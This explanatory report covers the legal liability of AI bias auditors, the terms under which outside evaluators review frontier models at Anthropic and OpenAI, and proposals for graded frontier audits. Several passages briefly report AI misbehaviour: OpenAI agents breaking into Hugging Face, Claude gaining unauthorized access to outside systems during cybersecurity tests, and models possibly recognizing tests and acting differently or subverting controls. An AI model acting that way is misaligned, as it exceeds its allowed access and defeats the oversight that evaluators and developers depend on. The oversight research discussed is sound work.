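The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26, a spokesperson confirmed that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies, whom it did not name (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

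The FTC's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly ask for marketing materials and for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) attributes that description to one unnamed source. A request for marketing materials would fit a deception case, but the FTC has not said that it is examining how either company describes outside tests. It also has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

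### Why a vendor's audit does not protect an employer

Under US discrimination law, an employer can be liable without intending to discriminate. If a selection method disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that the method is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. A bias audit checks only for disproportionate exclusion. Sorter's auditor did not examine whether a high score predicts good work, so the audit would not help the hospital justify using the tool.

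Good overall figures are not a complete defense either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The agency then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The US Supreme Court held 5–4 that this favorable final result did not excuse the test. An employer should therefore be wary of relying on a ratio that combines many jobs or employers.

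Federal agencies now do less to enforce this part of the law. An April 2025 executive order told them to give it lower priority, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Applicants can still sue, and some states have added rules about AI.

California's rules, in force since October 2025, say how an audit may count in such a case. Under the California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025), evidence of anti-bias testing is relevant to a discrimination claim or a defense, and so is "the lack of evidence". A court can consider the testing's quality, efficacy, recency and scope, the results, and the response to them. If the hospital were in California, the Sorter audit would look weak on most of these:

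| What a court can consider | What it would find in the Sorter audit |
|---|---|
| Quality | The ratios leave out 4,000 applicants who did not give their sex or race |
| Recency | The auditor tested version 3, and the hospital uses version 4 |
| Scope | The audit covers customer-service jobs, not nursing, and omits age and disability |
| Results | Black women have an impact ratio of 0.71 compared with white men |
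| Response | The company sold the tool for a new kind of job without investigating the 0.71 |

The hospital could submit the audit anyway, but the applicant's lawyer would then ask for the full report. California also requires employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years, which gives both sides better evidence than a summary.

California's rules do not require employers to test for bias, as CalChamber's *What Employers Should Know About Automated-Decision System (ADS) Regulations Starting Oct 1* points out. But an employer that hasn't tested has a weaker defense, which supports the description in Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry ‘Backdoor’ Mandate for Audits*. The Connecticut General Assembly adopted similar wording in *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026). Since October 1, 2026, employers there have not been able to defend against a discrimination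 complaint by saying they used an automated tool.

### Mobley v. Workday

California's rules also treat an employer's agent as an employer, including an agent that screens applicants with an automated system. *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in federal court in California in 2023, is the case furthest along in testing whether a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 positions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent.

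In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join together in an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and federal disability law to go ahead, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. The disability claim is that the software can reject people because of indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in work history.

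On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse permission for wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the available data did not include it. It also says the applicants describe the same rejections or silence whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 employers had done and nearly 500 had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

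No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that they did and says it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", but the case continues. If it goes to trial, the tests may matter a good deal, though the plaintiffs will be able to ask which groups, features and employers the tests covered.

An audit also doesn't help a company defend against a legal claim about something the audit didn't cover. BABL AI passed Eightfold's matching tool on its New York bias audits, but the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, allege that Eightfold builds profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure. Mills says this raises questions under consumer-reporting law.

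### When a certifier owes something to strangers

An auditor owes its client the work it agreed to do, but courts have been reluctant to let other readers of the audit sue for carelessness. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against accountants who had approved a failing company's balance sheet. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The accountants could still be liable for fraud. Many US states have since relaxed the rule for readers the auditor knew its client intended to influence.

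A seal meant for the public may create a wider duty. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman was hurt when she slipped in new shoes that carried *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal. A California appeals court held that she could sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation, because it had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and encouraged people to rely on the seal. An AI auditor that licenses its logo for sales slides has done something similar, but the hospital would be claiming for lost money, and courts are usually more willing to allow claims for physical injury.

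The largest modern dispute of this kind concerned breast implants. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system in its role as a "notified body", a private firm that a government designates to check medical devices under EU law. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence. After French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, PIP collapsed, and patients sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

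TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to inspect the quality system, not the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who sued for €40,000, replied that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the wrong silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all the steps needed to find out. The court also said that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim damages.

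National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's case in 2017, but in a health insurer's case in 2020 it ruled that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In France, an appeals court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021.

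These cases suggest that certifying a company's management system can create duties to the people who use its products, particularly when the law gives the certifier a protective role and the certifier has seen signs of trouble. A firm that awards a voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no such legal role, so a job applicant rejected by a certified company's hiring tool would have a weaker claim against it. The EU's AI Act uses notified bodies to assess some high-risk systems, but generally lets makers of hiring tools assess their own products.

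### Disclaimers, restricted use and liability caps

Auditors use several kinds of clause to limit their liability. A disclaimer states what the auditor did not conclude, as when BABL AI stated that it had not certified Harver's model as free of bias. A restricted-use clause names the people who may rely on the report. If the report on Sorter is "solely for the use of" Sorter's maker, the auditor can argue that the hospital was never an intended reader. A liability cap limits the damages, often to the audit fee or a multiple of it.

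A liability cap binds the client that signed the contract, but not a hospital that never saw it. A restricted-use clause can affect the hospital without its agreement, because the clause is evidence of whom the auditor meant to inform. That evidence is weaker if the auditor also approved a press release addressed to buyers. TRUSTe sold a seal for websites to show their visitors, while its terms forbade the visitors to rely on it. These clauses don't normally protect an auditor that knowingly lied, and some laws restrict them further. In the UK, for example, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

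### How liability can make audits narrower

Suppose an auditor charges $40,000 and faces a 1% chance of a $10 million claim. Its expected liability is $100,000, so it would have to charge far more, examine less or decline the job. If the contract caps its liability at the fee and no outsider can sue, its expected liability falls to $400 and it has little reason to be careful. A sensible level of liability is presumably somewhere between the two, but insurers have few past claims against AI auditors to base an estimate on.

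An audit that finds bias can become evidence against the vendor or employer that commissioned it. Sorter's maker might have been safer in court if nobody had calculated the 0.71. A company can have its lawyers commission the audit, which may keep the results confidential, but it usually loses that protection if it cites the audit in its defense.

Liability for misleading advertising probably does the least harm to auditing, because a vendor can avoid it by describing the audit accurately. IntelliVision can also comply with its order by making no claims about bias, which protects buyers from false statements but leaves them with no information about the software. Liability based on what an audit found is riskier for auditing, since it gives companies a reason not to audit. California's rules reduce that incentive by making a lack of testing relevant too, and they give credit for responding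 to a bad result.

Connecticut will try rewarding companies that have their AI models checked by outsiders. From July 2027, the state may approve up to five organizations to verify models against standards for preventing injury and other harms. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill, published in April before it passed, a company could use its verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk that the verification covered. The company would lose this benefit if it had misled the verifier, acted recklessly or ignored a required fix. *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment* (King and Ray, 2026) confirms that the version the legislature passed gives companies no defense against state enforcement. The maker of a hiring tool would gain little, because applicants who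 sue over bias rarely claim personal injury or property damage.

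## How outside reviewers of frontier models work, and what they may publish

Connecticut's verification scheme does not start until July 2027, but the companies that build frontier models already let outsiders examine the models under private contracts. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave some reviewers more access. The contracts determine what a reviewer can find out and how much of it the public can read.

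### From ten days of testing to a desk in the office

Outside reviewers used to do much of their testing just before a model's release. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did this when it assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic gave METR ten business days with the model, enough for a few tests. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text for Anthropic's system card.

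In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the most severe risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. A model may also recognize a test and behave differently. Apollo cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator at the time, so it stood to gain from the argument, but the example supports its case.

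In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar promise.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, and it provides their equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

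Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine the unpublished material and share their conclusions, along with what evidence they can. Where the evidence stays private, readers have to trust the evaluator's judgment. Anthropic therefore says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

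SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but with less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. So a buyer who reads that independent evaluators have examined Claude would need to know which ones. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

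### OpenAI's terms

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) includes OpenAI's descriptions of the work by METR and Goodfire.

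In each arrangement, the developer chose the reviewer.

| Reviewer | What it can see | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, much as an employee would | Risks from Anthropic's models | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four claims about whether models subvert controls | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
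| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehavior in that run, with priorities that METR sets | OpenAI can redact confidential material and request a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected internal tests and past transcripts | The quality of OpenAI's tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models |
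| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing costs, devices and workspace. Transluce therefore does not depend on a fee from the company it is assessing, but OpenAI can still influence it in other ways. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can refuse requests for more access. Transluce also presumably does not want to lose the larger assessment that the two intend to carry out in early 2027, after the pilot. As a safeguard, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

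The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious limit. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise when a company uses such models internally. Transluce will have access to at least one unreleased model, and the full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but customers will see only the results for released models.

OpenAI also controls what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. Before publishing a finding from them, Apollo must either establish it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI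 safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule would probably deter an employee who wants to report a problem discreetly.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. The contracts therefore gave assessors less access than Altman had promised in September. A vendor building on OpenAI's models would be wrong to tell customers that outside assessors have employee-level access at OpenAI.

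OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves credit for starting voluntarily, but he agrees that the pilot does not meet Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

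### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of October 20, 2026 shows what an outside reviewer can add even with limited access. It covers the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its previous report had rated that risk "very low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

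Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. Three of them carry much of the argument:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- It is very unlikely that they have severe misalignment across many situations that Anthropic has failed to notice.
- If a model were misaligned in some narrower way, Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

The second claim rests on four arguments, and Anthropic concludes from each only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can support a strong conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. If the models had learned in training to behave well whenever they recognized a test, for example, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones could both be falsely reassuring. Anthropic says in the section's list of limitations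 that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated the October terms, so they did not have employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions.

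METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because METR thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This reason is close to the first claim in Anthropic's argument. METR was less persuaded by the other claims, and gave much less weight to the models' alignment training and Anthropic's safeguards.

The conclusion might also hold for the next model if good safeguards made the July models safe, because the same safeguards could still protect people. But if the July models were safe because they lacked certain capabilities, every improvement in capability weakens the conclusion. A customer who buys access to a newer model cannot assume that METR's agreement still applies.

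Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### "Outside reviewer agrees risk is low"

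METR agreed with the company's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate. The company could still accurately put that headline on METR's review, and most readers would take it to mean that an independent expert had checked the evidence and found it convincing.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low. If a method would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 5% of the time when it is higher, a report of "low" should raise the reader's confidence to about 99%. If it would instead report "low" 60% of the time when the risk is higher, the reader's confidence should rise only to about 86%, though the headline would be the same. METR's doubt about the methods is of this kind.

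The headline would also leave out the date, METR's reason for agreeing, and the rise in Anthropic's own rating from "very low". Lack of space doesn't justify dropping the criticism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, fitted both the criticism and the agreement into ten words: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

The same headline would have suited an earlier METR review. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

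Among other problems, that review found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one in a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR wrote a second review anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and it advises people to read the original. People who read only the corrected report won't learn how much help Anthropic needed to correct it.

### What Anthropic redacted in November

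On November 5 METR published two more documents about Anthropic, both on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research matters for safety because people may have less time to notice and fix problems before a more powerful model arrives. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the company's rate of progress as a warning sign.

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more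 informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence matched its central estimate, so it was not false, but it implied a comfortable margin that the private figures did not show. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold.

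The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on much more private evidence. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is believable, because a competitor would want to know how Anthropic speeds up its research. The redactions also prevent readers from checking whether METR interpreted the evidence well, and METR says much of it was open to more than one plausible interpretation.

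METR's contract let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions were much more extensive than in METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

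Apollo negotiated a similar right, which it calls "meta-transparency", to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. The right is valuable because it stops a heavily redacted report from looking complete. But a company that quotes the report can leave out the statement about redactions, just as it can leave out any other limit.

### How developers cite outside tests

Developers often describe these tests fairly. OpenAI has written that independent evaluations "supplement" its own and that outside teams apply their own methods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that METR, Apollo and others had added "an additional layer of validation for key risks" before it released models such as o3. It said the assessors had received both early versions of o3 and the final release candidates.

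"Additional layer" is accurate, but "validation" could suggest that the testers had approved the model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had said it had relatively little time to test o3 and warned that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". METR also thought o3 might score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities. A low score can therefore be due to a short test, and a customer who reads "tested by METR" will not know that the test was short.

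Anthropic reported METR's findings more carefully in its system card for Mythos 5.1 than HireVue reported ORCAA's in its press release, because METR approved the wording. Approval prevents misquotation, but it doesn't make the underlying work more thorough. METR states at the top of its own web page that it worked under an unpaid agreement and that Anthropic could edit the text, and adds further down that most of the evidence came from the company. A salesperson could truthfully say that METR assessed the model and leave all this out.

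Buyers can check what an evaluator tested on the evaluator's own website. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the tests it has contributed to system cards. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, Apollo looked at strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. A hospital could not learn from that assessment whether GPT-5.6 gives sound medical advice.

Some researchers think even the word "audit" overstates what outside reviewers can do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results from alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also don't usually make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. By this argument, an auditor can check that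 a company ran the tests it described, but nobody can yet certify that a model is safe. Cotra still thinks outside groups should work toward verification and auditing roles, which she considers valuable.

### How independent the reviewers are

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared office where some of those employees also work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

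Gyges's strongest point is about authority, and it shows the weakness in Amodei's comparison of outside reviewers to bank supervisors. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, because the supervisor works for the government. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports a month after Gyges wrote, but METR still works there by invitation.

METR's published record suggests that its social ties have not stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. It criticized the company's evidence in May and October, and in November it said that the company might have crossed a warning threshold. It is harder to judge how far METR would take its criticism if it thought the risk was high and might lose its access by publishing.

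Outside review has also helped at least once before the reviewer had judged anything, because preparing the evidence exposed a gap in the developer's own search. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

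### The White House deadline

Outside review will soon become a formal commitment for more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report of December 3, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The date puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

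Companies must hire an auditor by the deadline, but much about the auditor's job is still unspecified, including which models and risks the auditor must examine, how much access it gets, and whether anyone outside the company will see its report. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so a company may have to hire an auditor a month before it knows the standards.

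It is also unclear how far existing arrangements count toward the pledge. Anthropic describes it as a commitment to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which is broad enough to include METR. OpenAI presents its November pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But Transluce's six weeks will not end until mid-January, so OpenAI could meet the deadline before Transluce has reported anything. Under Anthropic's wording, a company might even qualify with a contract that lets it veto publication, as the contract for METR's October review did.

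## Proposals for frontier audits that are harder to misuse

Nearly a year before the White House set its deadline, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of audit, along with rules on who may carry one out, who pays and what the public gets to read. The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some are employed by METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work if the proposals were adopted.

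### Why auditors should examine the company as well as the model

An auditor can be right about a model and still give a misleading picture of the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

A developer runs many models, including custom versions for customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors who examine only the best-behaved model learn little about the others. The developer can also change a product without touching the model, for instance by relaxing a filter or connecting the model to a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, so a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with the same task when it works as an agent that takes many small steps. A company that protects its public product well may also fail to protect its trade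 secrets, and a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without any of the company's filters.

The paper therefore proposes that auditors examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned. Interviews could show whether staff follow the written rules for releasing a model or skip steps to meet a deadline.

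Vendors already use ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover management, to imply that their products are safe. A favorable audit of the whole company would be even more tempting to misuse this way. The paper says that frontier audits cannot replace checks on how a system performs in a particular setting. A hospital, for example, would still need to know whether a chatbot gives sound medical advice.

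### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, given the access and time they had. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and some private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, and any deliberate concealment |
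| AAL-2, moderate | Months, about $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, safety documents, and staff in several departments | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results, and basic security failures | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | Everything about all models, and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, or collusion among several parties |
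| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several separately chosen teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The biggest practical difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is how much the auditor relies on what the company says about itself. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts it, while an AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that customers are getting the model that was tested. Buyers of Sorter, the fictional hiring tool, needed that last check because the company had replaced the audited version.

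At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. AAL-4 uses ideas from arms control. According to the proposal, governments might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

Only AAL-1 was in use when the paper appeared. Brundage and colleagues count among the first examples of AAL-1 METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant early investment. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

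METR's employee-like access at Anthropic partly meets AAL-2's requirements. But an auditor with that access would still have to spend months repeating tests and comparing written procedures with what staff do.

The paper concedes that an AAL-1 review would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. It uses the word anyway, because such a review gives outsiders more evidence than the company's own statements do. That is reasonable for researchers, but it lets a company advertise an "audit" after less work than an accountant would have to do before using the term.

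### Keeping the limits attached to the result

Sorter's public summary left out the auditor's worst finding. Under the proposal, every audit report would follow a standard structure covering scope, assurance level, conclusions and any reservations, reasoning, and recommendations. The scope section would list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any access the company refused. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors may.

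The company could publish a summary of the audit, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This might have stopped Sorter's maker from dropping the 0.71 figure, but it would not have stopped HireVue from altering ORCAA's sentence in a press release unless the auditor also had to approve press releases and sales slides.

Busy buyers need something shorter than a report. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that no established standard exists for reporting the context of an audit, and proposes a checklist that auditors could use for any type of assessment. The checklist covers who the auditor was, the scope, the methods, the auditor's access, the integrity of the process, and how others could review the work. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founders include METR and Transluce, has a similar standard called AEF-1, which calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and limits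 on publication. A purchasing officer could compare two vendors' cards and see, for example, that only one auditor had tested the current version of the vendor's product.

Audit results also go out of date. If there is a one in ten chance each week that a developer changes its product in a way that matters to the audit, the chance that the product still matches the version tested is about 35% after ten weeks (0.9^10). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and want the conclusion to lapse or drop to a lower level when those conditions change. Auditors would reassess slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to watch for changes in settings.

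Nobody has agreed on how large a change must be to trigger a new review. The developer would also be the first to know about a change and might prefer not to report it. Outsiders could catch some unreported changes with software such as stampr-AI, which checks whether the "fingerprint" of a model's responses has changed.

A company can keep showing an auditor's logo on its slides after the audit has expired, so buyers need somewhere to check. The paper suggests a public tracker that shows each company's safety policies, its lead auditor and the latest conclusions. This would expose outdated results, but a company could still hide a bad audit that was never added to the tracker. To prevent that, auditors would have to register each audit when they signed the contract, before anyone knew the result. The paper similarly recommends that auditors record their test methods in advance, so that nobody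 can choose the measure of success afterwards.

### Who would pay, and who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit and to earn the same fee whatever they find. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, and audit firms would have to avoid depending on any one client. Rules in other fields often treat dependence as a concern once one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, but frontier AI auditors have few potential clients. An auditor paid equally by the six companies in the White House accord, and by no one else, would get nearly 17% of its income from each.

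The authors admit that under these rules an auditor may still soften a report in the hope of more work or continued access. Their appendix on payment lists alternatives. Insurers or the businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay, a regulator could run a common fund, or the industry could pay a levy. The authors don't choose among these because there is little evidence on how well they work. They urged progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026, but under the accord companies hire their own auditors that December.

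The appendix favors having insurers and regulators pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it should want an accurate audit, but only for losses it covers. Some insurers have started to exclude AI harms from their policies, and the paper says elsewhere that insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

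A small levy could raise enough money. If the industry's revenue were $50 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million, enough for about 50 audits at the lowest estimate for AAL-2. But if each developer could still choose which auditor the fund paid, lenient auditors would keep getting the work. In the Gujarat experiment, the researchers both assigned the auditors and paid them from a pool.

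To address weak audits, the paper proposes tiered accreditation, with specialist qualifications in fields such as biosecurity, and an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. This body would set standards, inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could also give a second auditor the same access as the first to check whether both reach the same conclusion. It would be a private non-profit so that it could pay more than government salaries, but a government would approve its standards.

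### Rewriting "independently audited for safety"

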